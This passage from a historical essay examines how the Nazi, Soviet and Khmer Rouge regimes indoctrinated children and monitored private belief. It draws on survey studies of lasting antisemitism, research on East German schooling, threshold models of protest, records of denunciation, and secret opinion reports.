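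Some schoolwork contributed directly to persecution. Benjamin Ortmeyer, a specialist in Nazi education at Frankfurt's Goethe University, told the Press Herald that teachers set projects in which pupils searched church records for Jewish families who had recently converted to Christianity. Officials later used the names to draw up deportation lists.

The Hitler Youth reached children outside school. It had about 100,000 members when Hitler took office and more than two million by the end of 1933, largely because the government banned or absorbed most of its rivals. A law of December 1936 declared that all young Germans belonged to it, but gave officials few ways to force them to attend. A decree of March 1939 made service compulsory from ten to eighteen and introduced penalties for parents who kept their children away. Girls had parallel groups that led to the League of German Girls.

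Abdel Meseh's *Erziehung und Indoktrination von Kindern und Jugendlichen im Nationalsozialismus* (2026) compares school curricula with the youth organisations. It finds that lessons mainly taught knowledge and loyalty, while the youth groups built emotional attachment through rituals, sport and shared experiences. The groups also taught doctrine, and racial ideology filled 45 of the 105 pages of the Hitler Youth's official handbook.

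Compulsory membership brought many children who disliked the drill into the Hitler Youth, and some rebelled. Working-class teenagers in Cologne and other western cities formed gangs, known as Edelweiss Pirates, that went hiking without permission and fought Hitler Youth patrols. Enthusiasm could also wear off. Hans and Sophie Scholl had been keen youth leaders in the 1930s. In February 1943 the regime executed them for distributing the leaflets of the White Rose, a resistance group in Munich.

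### The Pioneers and Pavlik Morozov

The Soviet government founded the Young Pioneers in 1922 for children from about ten to fourteen. Membership grew from around two million in 1926 to nearly fourteen million by 1940. Pioneers wore red neckerchiefs, promised to follow Lenin's teachings and campaigned against drinking and religion, sometimes in their own homes. After the August 1932 decree on collective-farm property, officials stationed some Pioneers on watchtowers to guard the harvest from hungry villagers.

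The movement's most famous hero was Pavlik Morozov, a boy of about thirteen from Gerasimovka, a village in the Urals. According to the official story, he told the authorities that his father, the head of the village council, was selling false papers to deported kulaks. Relatives then murdered him and his younger brother in September 1932. A court sentenced four members of the family to death. Newspapers, songs and school readers presented Pavlik as a child who had put the state before his father.

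For *Comrade Pavlik* (2005), the historian Catriona Kelly studied the police file on the murder of Pavlik Morozov. She found little reliable evidence that the boy had denounced his father for political reasons, or that he had been a Pioneer. His father had left the family for another woman, which would have been reason enough for a quarrel. But children could still learn from the legend what their rulers admired.

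There is no reliable count of the children who imitated Pavlik Morozov. The Soviet press praised a number of young informers, but the party soon became less comfortable with his example. From the mid-1930s it promoted stable families and respect for parents, which was hard to reconcile with celebrating a boy who had sent his father to a camp.

Families also taught children things that schools condemned. Grandmothers had babies baptised and taught children prayers. In the suppressed 1937 census, religious belief was much less common among young adults than among old people. Soviet schooling probably contributed to this difference, as did the closure of churches and the move to the towns, but people in many countries also become more religious as they age.

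### Taking children from their parents in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge relied much less on schools. Their four-year plan of 1976 divided a child's day between study and work, but many cooperatives offered only an hour or two of songs and slogans, and some offered nothing. Instead, the regime weakened the family. In many districts cadres moved children into separate work groups from about age seven or eight, and sent older ones to mobile brigades, where they slept far from their parents. The children learned songs that described Angkar as their new mother and father.

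Cadres used some of these children as spies. Cambodian village houses stand on stilts, so a child sitting under the floor at night could hear what a family said in bed. Parents now had reason to be careful in front of children they used to correct.

The Khmer Rouge had recruited boys and girls as soldiers since the civil war. Nhem En joined at about ten and by sixteen was photographing prisoners at S-21. The prison's commander, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, preferred adolescents from poor peasant families as guards because he thought them easy to mould. These recruits had food, a weapon and power over adults, and they faced torture for mistakes, so their obedience does not prove that they believed what they were told.

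In her memoir *First They Killed My Father* (2000), Loung Ung describes a training camp for child soldiers where she lived at about seven or eight, during the last years of Khmer Rouge rule. She chanted the slogans and learned to hate the Vietnamese, but she also hated Pol Pot because soldiers had taken her father away. She was recalling early childhood some twenty years later, so the details are uncertain. Still, she shows that a child separated from her family and indoctrinated daily could obey the regime while privately hating it.

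### What Germans believed fifty years later

Germany has the best statistical evidence on whether the effects of such teaching lasted. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used the 1996 and 2006 rounds of the German General Social Survey. Their sample was about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities whose parents and grandparents were German. Interviewers had asked seven questions about Jews, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7, with 7 the most hostile.

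The study counted respondents as committed anti-Semites only if they strongly agreed, with a score of 6 or 7, with each of three claims: that Jews have too much influence in the world, that they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and that they exploit their status as victims for financial gain. About 4 per cent of respondents met this definition, and nearly half of the towns had none who did.

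About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s were classed as committed anti-Semites, nearly three times the share among those born after 1950 and more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. After controlling for education, sex, views of the economy and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than other respondents to be committed anti-Semites. Among those other respondents, the share was 3.6 per cent. The gap fell to 3.9 points when they compared the 1930s group only with other people born before 1950, so part of the larger figure comes from the decline of antisemitism among younger Germans.

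Even among people born in the 1930s, who made up about 17 per cent of the sample, only 10 per cent, or roughly 80 people, were committed anti-Semites. This generation's average answer to all seven questions, which also covered equal rights and Jewish neighbours, was 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale than that of other generations, so a typical member was only slightly more hostile to Jews.

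The difference was larger in places with a history of antisemitism. Voigtländer and Voth measured this by the votes that anti-Semitic parties won in the six national elections from 1890 to 1912. Their estimates, with controls, imply that the extra share of committed anti-Semites among people born in the 1930s, in percentage points, was

extra share = 4.3 + 39.9 × *v*

where *v* is the parties' average share of the local vote, written as a fraction. In a town where they had won nothing, the extra share was 4.3 points. Where they had won a tenth of the vote (*v* = 0.1), it was 8.3 points. The Nazi radio broadcasts had also worked best where prejudice already existed. But the 4.3 points matter too, because they suggest that growing up under the Nazis had some effect even in towns with no such voting record.

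*(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that in the towns where Social Democrats and Communists had been strongest in the 1920s, people born between 1920 and 1939 were not significantly more antisemitic than other generations. Parents and neighbours there may have contradicted what children heard at school, though parents who did so took a risk.

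### Did the schools cause it?

The survey evidence shows that growing up in Nazi Germany was associated with greater hostility to Jews half a century later, but it is less clear that schools were responsible. Every German child of the right age went to a Nazi-run school, so Voigtländer and Voth had no unexposed group of the same age for comparison. They attributed the extra antisemitism to schools and the Hitler Youth largely by ruling out other explanations. Radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head varied between towns, but none of these predicted it. Ruling them out does not separate the effect of schooling from that of anything else all German children experienced.

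The children's ages are also a problem. The Hitler Youth took children at ten, so anyone born after 1935 was too young to join, and someone born in 1939 was six when the war ended. In the 2012 version, the researchers grouped the birth years differently and found that about 7 per cent of each ten-year group from 1915 to 1944 were committed anti-Semites, with the middle group highest. The sharp peak in the 1930s therefore depends partly on where the decades begin, and people born in the early 1940s never attended a Nazi school. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children favour their own group from a very early age. They cite Alfons Heck, a Hitler Youth member who remembered absorbing nationalist teaching at five or six. This makes an early effect plausible, but at that age parents probably mattered at least as much as teachers.

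The long delay before the surveys also makes the results harder to interpret. A person born in 1935 was 61 at the first survey and had lived through post-war re-education and five decades of public condemnation of Nazism, so the effect in 1945 may have been much larger than the part that survived. But some of the hostility may have begun after the war. Nazi teachers could not have taught pupils that Jews were exploiting the Holocaust for money, and Germans might agree with that claim because they resented being blamed for their parents' crimes. This resentment is unlikely to explain everything, because scores were also higher on the average of seven questions, most of which do not concern victim status.

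The results for men born in the 1920s are the most puzzling. These men spent longer in Nazi schools and youth groups than younger boys, and like women of their age they had higher average antisemitism scores. But committed anti-Semites were unusually common only among the women. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the male fanatics had died. Many volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, and fewer men of this age survived to enter the sample in towns with more antisemitic activity before and during Nazi rule. Voth acknowledged in the Durango Herald that "we can't prove" this explanation.

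War deaths alone could explain the gap only if committed anti-Semites died at a much higher rate than the other men. Suppose that 10 per cent of these men had been committed anti-Semites and that 30 per cent of the whole group died. For the share of committed anti-Semites among survivors to fall to 5 per cent, about 65 per cent of them would have had to die, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated that about 35 per cent of Waffen-SS men died, only a little above the army's 31 per cent. Fanatics may have taken greater risks wherever they served, but deaths are unlikely to account for the whole gap. Combat and captivity may have changed some survivors' minds, and with so few committed anti-Semites in the sample, chance could also explain part of the gap.

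The war might also explain the hostility among younger children, many of whom lost fathers or homes. In 2012, Voigtländer and Voth tested part of this explanation and found that neither the amount of rubble in a city nor the share of flats destroyed was related to later antisemitism, even among people born between 1920 and 1939. The test is imperfect, since families moved and the authorities evacuated many city children to camps run with the help of the Hitler Youth. It also leaves out bereavement and hunger, but these would not easily explain why the difference was largest where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914. Nazi teaching, including youth groups and what adults repeated at home, remains the most likely cause of at least part of the difference.

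### East Germany before and after 1990

Voigtländer and Voth had no survey from a regime's last months, but one exists for communist East Germany (1949–1990). Elsayed, Hilbig, Riaz and Ziblatt (2025) used it to estimate how each additional year of East German schooling affected political attitudes.

The study uses a sudden change, or kink, in how years of communist schooling in East Germany varied with year of birth. People born between 1945 and 1971 spent about twelve years in East German schools. Those born in 1971 were finishing school when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Each later birth year meant one year less of communist schooling, and people born in 1984 had none.

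If schooling affects an attitude, the graph of that attitude should bend at the same place. The estimate is

effect of one year = (slope after 1971 − slope before 1971) ÷ (−1)

If support for capitalism were level across birth years up to 1971 and then rose by 4 percentage points with each later birth year, a year of East German schooling would have lowered support by 4 points. The method allows attitudes to vary with age, as long as nothing else changes the trend at the 1971 birth year.

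About 5,000 East Germans answered the survey in 1989–90. Among both men and women, those with more schooling were less supportive of capitalism, more supportive of reformed socialism and more opposed to joining West Germany. The estimated effect of each year of schooling ranged from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 6.7 points, depending on the question and the group. The younger respondents had not yet had any Western schooling, so West German teaching cannot explain these differences. However, many people also leave school and start work or military service at 18, which could by itself change their politics.

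Elsayed and colleagues then looked at surveys from 2016 to 2019. Men with more East German schooling were still less satisfied with the market economy, less willing to call East Germany a dictatorship, and more likely to support Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a radical-right party. Among women, the estimates were five to ten times smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. West Germans born in the same years showed no such pattern, which makes a nationwide cause unlikely.

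Elsayed and colleagues suggest that women adapted more readily than men to the new system. Younger East German women did increasingly better than men in education after reunification, but this is only suggestive, because women born before 1971 had already left school. East German teachers taught anti-fascism and international socialism, so men who vote for the AfD, a radical-right party, are hardly following what they were taught, though they may have kept a distrust of Western institutions.

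If researchers had studied only women, and only in 2017, they would have concluded that East German schools had no effect. Late surveys can therefore miss effects that were real at the time. The German results from the Nazi period do not point to a general difference between the sexes either, since women born in the 1920s were unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites and men were not.

### Reluctant teachers in Poland and a Finnish experiment

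Schools can indoctrinate pupils only to the extent that teachers cooperate. By the 1980s many Polish teachers supported the opposition trade union Solidarity, and pupils, parents and teachers did not take the communist civics lessons seriously. Lindskog and Carelli (2024), who used compulsory-schooling reforms in 15 European countries to study support for autocratic leaders, stress personal influence as well as the regime's ideology.

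Before 1954, pupils in Polish schools heard stories such as one about an American millionaire who left his fortune to his dog while poor children lived nearby. That year the government removed Marxist-Leninist material from most subjects. In *Long-Lasting Effects of Communist Indoctrination in School*, Costa-Font, García-Hombrados and Nicińska (2020) compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who received different amounts of the new teaching. Each additional year of the new teaching raised the chance of finishing secondary school by 1.6 percentage points and of being in work in 2002 by 1.5 points. These are careful estimates from a large census sample, but they concern education and work, so they cannot show whether the earlier lessons changed what pupils believed.

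A small Finnish experiment comes closer to testing the effect of lesson content. In the municipality of Pirkkala, two year groups of eleven-year-olds learned history and social studies from Marxist material between 1973 and 1975. Meriläinen's *Communism in the Classroom* reports that as adults they earned less, worked less and more often chose left-leaning or civic-minded occupations. Rantala's *Taloustieteilijät arvioivat marxilaisen koulukokeilun vaikutuksia* (2025) puts the loss of income at 10 per cent and describes the evidence of more negative views of the market economy as only suggestive. Rantala doubts that a few hours of history a week could have such large effects, and thinks that committed class teachers may have influenced pupils in every subject. Since the experiment took place in one municipality, some other local change could also be responsible.

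Changing a syllabus seems to have modest effects in an open society, where pupils are free to read and argue about anything they like. Braghieri and Eichmeyer (2024) surveyed more than 2,000 people in a German state where some year groups had studied East Germany in their final years of school and others had studied Nazi Germany. About twelve years later, those who had studied East Germany supported extreme left-wing ideas slightly less, by 0.10 standard deviations.

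### What schools could do in ten years

Schooling cannot explain why the three societies changed so quickly. A German who started school in 1933 was about eighteen when the war ended, so nobody much older had been schooled entirely under the Nazis. Philipp Bouhler, Karl Brandt and Viktor Brack, who ran the T4 killings, had all left school before Hitler came to power. Pol Pot, born in the 1920s, had been a schoolteacher in Phnom Penh.

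Within a decade, a regime could do a good deal to indoctrinate children through existing schools. German officials had excluded Jewish children from state schools by the end of 1938, so younger pupils grew up without Jewish classmates who might have contradicted the textbook. A boy who was ten in 1933 was eighteen in 1941, old enough to fight on the eastern front after eight years of Nazi teaching. The Bolsheviks had slightly longer. Lev Kopelev was five at the time of the revolution and about twenty when he supported the grain collections, by which time the party had many activists who barely remembered the old order. The Khmer Rouge, in power for less than four years, could turn a frightened twelve-year-old into a guard but did not have time to educate a generation.

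A regime needs at least a generation before most parents and teachers have grown up with its morality. Until then, it depends on adults who remember other rules, and some of them pass those rules on. The Nazis never reached that point, but Voigtländer and Voth found signs of how the process might have continued. In towns where people born in the 1930s were especially likely to be committed antisemites, antisemitism was also higher among people born after 1945, including those born after 1975. This held after they accounted for how the towns had voted before the First World War. Parents probably passed on some of what they had learned, although whatever made a town receptive to Nazi teaching in the 1930s may still have influenced its children decades later.

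## Fear, denunciation and private belief

On 29 March 1936 Germans voted on a single list of Nazi candidates and on the army's move into the Rhineland, a border region closed to German troops by the Treaty of Versailles. Officially, 99 per cent of the electorate turned out and 98.8 per cent of voters said yes. Yet only a third of voters had chosen the Nazis in November 1932, and nearly everyone who voted in 1936 had left school before Hitler took office. Some had changed their minds, many were pleased about the Rhineland, and the regime allowed no opponents to stand. Even so, many people must have voted for a government they privately disliked.

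The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view one does not hold in order to gain rewards or avoid penalties. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people weigh three things before they speak: whether their words could affect the outcome, how others will treat them, and how much lying will bother them. In a country of more than sixty million, one person's words almost never affect the outcome, so the choice usually depends on the other two. A postman with three children may hate lying but still hang out a flag because he fears how others will treat him if he doesn't.

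Kuran borrows the Czech playwright Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the slogan and only wants the authorities to leave him alone. But people walking past can't tell this from the sign, so a neighbour who leaves her own window bare stands out a little more.

### One arrest among a hundred people

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of how people decide whether to join others in acting. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model works equally well for moral protest.

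Suppose a town council bans Jewish children from the swimming pool and 100 residents privately think the ban is wrong. One woman will object whatever anybody else does, so her threshold is 0. A second resident will object once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. When the woman with threshold 0 complains to the council, the resident with threshold 1 objects too, then the resident with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have objected.

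Now suppose the police arrest the woman with threshold 0 the night before. The resident with threshold 1 waits for somebody else to begin, and so does everyone after him, so nobody objects. The other 99 still think the ban is wrong, but to a visitor the town would seem to accept it.

In symbols, let *r* be the number of people who have objected so far and *F*(*r*) the number still at liberty whose threshold is *r* or lower. The protest grows as long as *F*(*r*) is greater than *r*, and it stops when

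*F*(*r*) = *r*

Before the arrest, *F*(*r*) is *r* + 1 for every *r* from 0 to 99, so the protest grows until everyone has joined. After the arrest, *F*(0) is 0, so nobody objects first and the protest never starts. If the police had arrested the person with threshold 50 instead, 50 people would have objected and the other 49 would have kept quiet.

The council might not need to arrest anyone. Suppose the penalty for objecting is 100 − *n* once *n* other people have objected, because a crowd is harder to punish than one person, and residents object when honesty is worth at least as much to them as the penalty. If honesty is worth 100 to the boldest resident, 99 to the next, and so on down to 1 for the most timid, these values produce the thresholds in the example. If the council then raises the penalty by one unit, even the boldest resident waits for someone else to object first, and again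 nobody begins.

Real thresholds are never so neatly spaced, and people usually see only what their own friends and colleagues do, so most protests would stall even without an arrest. The town would also have been just as quiet if all 100 residents had approved of the ban, which means historians can't tell from the quiet alone whether people approved.

Bernhard Lichtenberg, a Catholic priest at St Hedwig's Cathedral in Berlin, came about as close as anyone to a threshold of zero, meaning a willingness to dissent publicly even if no one else did. From November 1938 he prayed aloud for the Jews. In 1941 two students heard and reported him, and the Gestapo arrested him. He served a prison sentence and died in 1943 on the way to the Dachau concentration camp.

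### Denunciation and the Gestapo

The Gestapo was small. In 1937 it had 22 officials in Würzburg to cover all of Lower Franconia, a region of about 840,000, or one official for every 38,000 people. Even at its largest, in 1944, it employed only about 32,000 people in Germany and the occupied countries, including clerks. East Germany's secret police later employed about 91,000 for a population of about 16 million.

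The Gestapo could manage with so few officers because other people brought it information. The historian Robert Gellately examined 175 Würzburg case files on sexual relations or friendship between Jews and non-Jews, and found that 57 per cent had begun with a denunciation, a report to the authorities by a member of the public. Reinhard Mann's earlier sample of 825 Düsseldorf cases gave a figure of 26 per cent, but it covered Gestapo cases of all kinds and so is the better guide to the Gestapo's work as a whole. The difference makes sense because officers could watch a known communist but would seldom discover a private friendship with a Jew by themselves.

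Where Mann could identify an informer's motive, it was more often a personal quarrel than political loyalty. A tenant who wanted a neighbour's flat could denounce him to the police without believing in Nazi racial theory. The neighbour had to assume that anyone with a grudge might report what he said.

People also risked penalties short of arrest. In a memoir quoted in the notes to *The German People and the Destruction of the European Jews* (1973), a former Munich reporter says he lost his job for careless remarks about the new government and expected to end up in a camp. According to Nolzen's *The Nazi Party and Its Violence Against the Jews, 1933–1939*, party activists stood outside Jewish shops in March 1933 and photographed the customers. The customers had no way of knowing who would see the pictures.

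### Soviet and Cambodian surveillance

Soviet citizens had even more reason to inform on others, because failing to report a counter-revolutionary crime was itself a crime. When the police arrested a factory manager in 1937, his colleagues had to explain at a public meeting why they had not noticed that he was an enemy, so it was safer to have accused him first. Prisoners under torture named friends and workmates, whom the police then arrested and tortured for more names. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick also found letters of denunciation from the 1930s that look much like attempts to gain a room in a shared flat.

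Denunciation explains only part of the roughly 1.5 million Soviet arrests of 1937–38. Officers could fill their quotas from existing police lists of former kulaks, ex-prisoners and priests, and in the national operations they looked for people with Polish or German names. A neighbour's silence therefore made little difference for many victims. Informing probably mattered more in offices, universities and the party, where it led people to say nothing in front of colleagues.

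The Khmer Rouge watched people where they worked and slept. Cadres divided cooperatives into small groups of families or workers, each with a leader who answered for the others, and local militiamen called *chhlop* listened outside houses at night. At frequent meetings, people had to criticise their own faults and one another's. Officials made the new people write or recite their life stories repeatedly and compared the versions, so anyone who had lied about their past had to keep to the same lie. Haing Ngor, a doctor who survived by claiming to be a taxi driver, describes in his memoir how he could not practise medicine openly even when his wife was dying in childbirth.

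Survivors recall a saying that Angkar had as many eyes as a pineapple. They also recall advice to "plant a kapok tree", which meant keeping quiet to stay alive, because the Khmer word *kor* can mean either kapok or mute.

### Consent or coercion in Germany

Gellately argues that the Nazi police relied on widespread consent. In *Backing Hitler* (2001) he shows that newspapers reported openly on concentration camps and harsh new police powers, and he believes many readers approved because the targets were communists, criminals and outsiders. Informers came forward voluntarily, and most elderly Germans surveyed in the 1990s said they had not been afraid of arrest.

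Richard J. Evans disputes this in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, a 2006 lecture. He points out that the first targets were not a small fringe. In November 1932 the Social Democrats and Communists had together won 37 per cent of the vote, more than the Nazis. The new government detained well over 100,000 people in 1933, many of them members of these two parties. The number of camp prisoners had fallen below 4,000 by 1935, but only because the courts had taken over much of the repression, and ordinary prisons held about 23,000 political offenders. Evans adds that denunciation was rare. Local records from Lippe, which had about 176,000 inhabitants, contain only 292 denunciations for the whole period of Nazi rule, or about two a month.

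Evans has the stronger argument about the police. A small Gestapo is poor evidence of consent, since in Granovetter's example one arrest is enough to silence 99 people. The same newspaper reports about the camps could reassure a conservative shopkeeper and terrify a trade unionist. The filmed crowds are also poor evidence of consent. Peukert (1989) notes that film-makers posed and edited many of the famous scenes, and that the terror made it dangerous not to look enthusiastic.

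But fear does not explain everything. In 1936 Catholics in Oldenburg protested against an order to remove crucifixes from schools, and officials withdrew it. Officials in Bavaria also backed down in 1941, after mothers threatened to keep their children out of school. The historian Stoltzfus argues that Hitler was willing to give way for a time because he believed that a collapse of support at home had lost Germany the First World War. Germans could evidently protest together, and sometimes win, when an issue mattered enough to them, but they never protested on that scale against the exclusion of Jews. Defending Jews was more dangerous than defending crucifixes, as Lichtenberg's case shows, but the contrast also suggests that fewer people wanted to do it.

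### What the secret reports can show

The Nazi government did not trust its own election results, so it asked officials to report secretly on what people thought. Historians have since compared these reports with two other collections. In *Die Deutschen und die Judenverfolgung im Spiegel von Geheimberichten*, Bajohr (2016) assesses how useful each is as evidence of attitudes to Jews.

The regime received reports from the Gestapo, the SS security service and local mayors. Their superiors wanted accurate reports, but many of the writers were convinced Nazis who protected the party. When Hitler Youth leaders had attacked Jews, for instance, a report might call the attackers "young people". Foreign consuls wrote more freely and had no reason to flatter the party, though they dealt with Germans as outsiders. The exiled Social Democratic leadership collected reports that former members smuggled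 out between 1934 and 1940. These members could talk to workmates who would never have confided in an official, but they hoped to find opposition and at first tended to see it everywhere.

All three kinds of observer recorded opposition to particular measures. In June 1935 the Hitler Youth disrupted a Jewish community event in Hechingen, in south-west Germany. Workers at local Jewish firms threatened to leave the German Labour Front unless their employers received an apology. Officials refused the demand but promised to prevent a repeat. The Gestapo attributed the threat to the workers' fear for their jobs. Farmers kept selling to Jewish cattle dealers who paid above the market price. People also told jokes, including one that an official copied down in 1935, in which a small Jewish man leads an escaped lion back to its cage and the next day's newspaper condemns the Jewish lout who pulled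 a poor defenceless lion by the mane.

The German public objected much less to anti-Jewish laws than to anti-Jewish violence. Officials reported that people were very satisfied with the Nuremberg Laws of 1935. They had reason to exaggerate, but the Social Democrats soon reported something similar. In 1935 their informants claimed that attacks on Jews had no public support. A year later they wrote that most people believed there was a "Jewish question", and that even many socialists were content to see Jews lose rights as long as the methods were not too harsh.

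### Reactions to the pogrom of November 1938

The best-known figure for German opinion comes from a police inquiry. On 14 November 1938, days after the Kristallnacht pogrom, the Gestapo chief in Bielefeld sent local offices questions about the damage. He also asked how the population had reacted, and for the names, addresses and words of anyone who had criticised the pogrom. The mayor of Borgentreich, a rural district in Westphalia, replied that many people had not understood the operation, or had not wanted to. He wrote that some felt sorry for the Jews, especially because of the damage to their property and the arrest of the men. He estimated that at least 60 per cent of the local population thought this way.

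Schrafstetter and Steinweis, in *The German People and the Holocaust*, give good reasons for caution about the mayor of Borgentreich's estimate that at least 60 per cent of the people there disapproved of the pogrom. He may have guessed. He might have understated the criticism to avoid looking like a poor Nazi, or exaggerated it because he thought the pogrom was a mistake. Nobody knows how typical Borgentreich was. Even if he was right, up to 40 per cent did not disapprove.

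Other observers also thought that most people disapproved. According to Bajohr, the American consul general in Stuttgart reported that many people were bowing their heads in shame, but estimated that at least 20 per cent were satisfied with the pogrom. An Italian diplomat, whose government was friendly to Hitler's, described the mood as deeply indignant. In *A German Pogrom*, Steinweis (2009) accepts that the majority disapproved but draws on post-war trial records to stress how many did not. Crowds laughed and applauded while synagogues burned, and thousands of people who had not joined in the destruction stole Jewish property.

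Historians disagree about why people disapproved of the pogrom. The usual view is that most of them minded the disorder and waste more than the suffering. The reports contain many such complaints, but their writers may have encouraged this impression, since it was safer to tell the Gestapo that one regretted the damage than that one pitied the victims. Wolf Gruner studied the log books of almost 300 Berlin police precincts, together with trials for insulting the government. According to Schrafstetter and Steinweis's summary of his findings, the people the police recorded criticising the pogrom mainly expressed moral outrage and pity for the victims. These people may not have been typical, because Berlin was less Nazi than most places and they were bold enough to get into trouble. Even so, the usual view probably underestimates moral disapproval.

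Even private diaries can leave a writer's beliefs unclear. Lore Walb, a nineteen-year-old admirer of the Nazis in the town of Alzey, wrote nothing in hers between 6 November and the end of the year. A historian who had only the diary might have thought that she did not care. Almost sixty years later, she concluded that she had sensed a great crime but could not write about it without questioning everything she believed.

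### Müller-Claudius's interviews

The psychologist Michael Müller-Claudius tried to learn Nazi Party members' private views by steering ordinary conversations towards the Jews. He spoke to 41 members after the 1938 pogrom and to a second group in 1942. According to a 1984 review in The New York Review of Books, the second group numbered 65, but Ian Kershaw, who also used the interviews, gives 61.

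| Reaction to persecution of Jews | 1938 | 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Indignant or troubled | 63% | 26% |
| Noncommittal or indifferent | 32% | 69% |
| Approving | 5% | 5% |

The 1938 percentages correspond to 26, 13 and 2 people. If the samples had been random, chance could have moved the 63 per cent by about 15 points either way and the 26 per cent by about 11, so the fall from 63 to 26 per cent would still be too large to explain by chance. But Müller-Claudius chose whom to talk to, judged the answers himself and published them only after the war. Accounts also differ on how strongly the 26 per cent felt. The New York Review of Books calls them extremely indignant, whereas Kershaw describes most of them as uncertain or uneasy.

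The interviews are still valuable because they suggest that few party members openly approved, even when talking to someone they had no particular reason to fear. It is harder to say what happened to the indignation. Party members may have cared less by 1942, after three years of war, or they may have become more careful, since the subject was now deportation and killing rather than the shops wrecked in their own streets in 1938.

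### Indifferent or complicit?

Kershaw concluded from his study of Bavaria that most Germans were largely indifferent and, except at moments like November 1938, seldom thought about Jews at all. He famously wrote that hatred built the road to Auschwitz, but indifference paved it. He found a small number of fanatical Jew-haters, many more people with older and milder prejudices, and a still larger group who were indifferent or slightly sympathetic.

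The Israeli historian Otto Dov Kulka thought Kershaw's term "indifference" too mild and preferred "passive complicity". *The German Population and the Jews in the Third Reich*, his reply to Kershaw with Aron Rodrigue, describes reactions in the 1930s ranging from open objections by devout Christians and communists to complaints that the measures were too moderate. According to the Washington Examiner's *One Historian's Quest*, Kulka pointed to popular approval of the yellow star that Jews had to wear from September 1941 and to a steady wish for them to leave Germany. Kershaw conceded in 1986 that "indifference" was not an ideal word. A reviewer in The Forward later complained that it was still too lenient on ordinary Germans.

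The dispute is partly about words. Indifference is a state of mind, while complicity is a judgement on what someone did or failed to do, and a person can be complicit because he was indifferent. But the two men also disagreed about whether most Germans wanted the Jews gone, and on this Bajohr's evidence favours Kulka. By 1938–39 Nazi officials, foreign consuls and exiled socialists all described a broad anti-Jewish consensus that accepted the exclusion and expulsion of Jews but rejected open violence. The socialists had wanted to find the opposite, and their informants heard what people said among friends, so fear alone cannot explain the consensus.

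Bajohr does not extend this consensus to murder. American diplomats heard many critical remarks when the government introduced the yellow star, which counts against Kulka's example. When the deportations began a few weeks later, a minority jeered, and some bystanders complained that the authorities were letting Jews ride to the station in comfortable city buses. A larger group showed no reaction, which could mean approval, indifference or embarrassment. Others objected, though usually on narrow grounds. In Minden, the SS security service heard complaints that it was too harsh to send old people east in winter, when many would not survive the journey. Most of these critics were older, and many were well off.

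Fulbrook (2022) argues in *Complicity and the Holocaust in Eastern Europe* that the main change took place before the war. At first, most Germans conformed out of fear or because they wanted the opportunities on offer. By about 1935 they were actively complying with rules that separated them from Jews, and many, especially the young, came to believe in what they were doing. Others complied despite their doubts. Fulbrook counts passivity as a form of complicity because the regime needed it. The regime does seem to have needed it, but it is less clearly fair to call someone complicit who had no effective way to object. Fulbrook herself thinks that people who later pleaded ignorance had often really been powerless.

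### Private belief in the Soviet Union

The Soviet census of January 1937 is a rare case in which a dictatorship asked its whole adult population about a belief it disapproved of. Census-takers asked about religion in person and wrote the answer on a form with the respondent's name, and rumours spread that the authorities would punish or mark believers. Even so, 55 million people, about 57 per cent of those who answered, said they were believers. The true number was probably higher, since people had good reason to hide their faith. However, some people also had a reason to declare it, because other rumours said that churches would reopen if enough people did.

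Answers to the religion question do not show what believers thought about deporting kulaks. The Soviet police also collected remarks about politics, as the Gestapo did. The historian Sarah Davies used police reports from Leningrad in *Popular Opinion in Stalin's Russia* (1997). She found workers who complained about prices and privileged officials, often using the regime's own language of exploitation against it. These workers had accepted some of the official morality and used it to condemn their rulers.

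In 1950–51 Harvard researchers held several hundred long interviews with former Soviet citizens who had ended up in the West after the war, and collected almost 3,000 questionnaires. Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer reported in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959) that most of these refugees hated the secret police and the collective farms, but many wanted to keep free schooling, public medical care and state ownership of heavy industry. Younger people tended to accept more of the system than older ones.

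Refugees who refused to go home were not typical of Soviet citizens, and they were talking to Americans during the Cold War. Both circumstances should have encouraged them to condemn everything Soviet, so their praise for parts of the system is more believable than their criticism. "Support" is too crude a word for their attitudes, because a refugee could sincerely accept the state's duty to provide for everyone and also sincerely reject the terror.

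Orlando Figes's *The Whisperers* (2007) describes how concealment harmed families. It draws on interviews and papers from hundreds of families, which researchers collected with the help of Memorial, a Russian organisation that documented repression. Antonina Golovina was eight when the police deported her as a kulak's daughter. She later hid her origins, became a doctor and joined the Communist Party. She told neither of her two husbands, and learned much later that both had also hidden suspect family backgrounds. Critics have found errors in Figes's use of some interviews, and elderly people may remember their younger selves as more sceptical than they were. But concealment on this scale is hard to explain unless people were afraid at the time.

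Jochen Hellbeck objects to the assumption that a Soviet citizen's "true self" must have secretly opposed the regime. Stepan Podlubny, one of the diarists he studied, was also a kulak's child living under a false identity. He lived in Moscow and feared exposure, but he also wanted to become the good Soviet worker he pretended to be, and he treated his doubts as a sickness to overcome. His faith weakened badly after the police arrested his mother in 1937.

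Podlubny and Golovina told much the same lie about their families, so their outward behaviour cannot show which of them believed. Podlubny's diary is better evidence than a memory recorded seventy years later, but anyone who kept a frank diary in 1937 was unusual. Figes and Hellbeck probably both describe something common, but there is no way to tell how common.

### The lack of evidence from Cambodia

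Almost no comparable evidence exists for Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge took no census of beliefs and kept no known series of reports on popular opinion. No foreign consuls travelled around the country, and very few people had paper or dared to keep a diary. The largest body of personal statements comes from the S-21 prison, where interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed to mostly imaginary plots, so the statements reflect what the interrogators wanted to hear.

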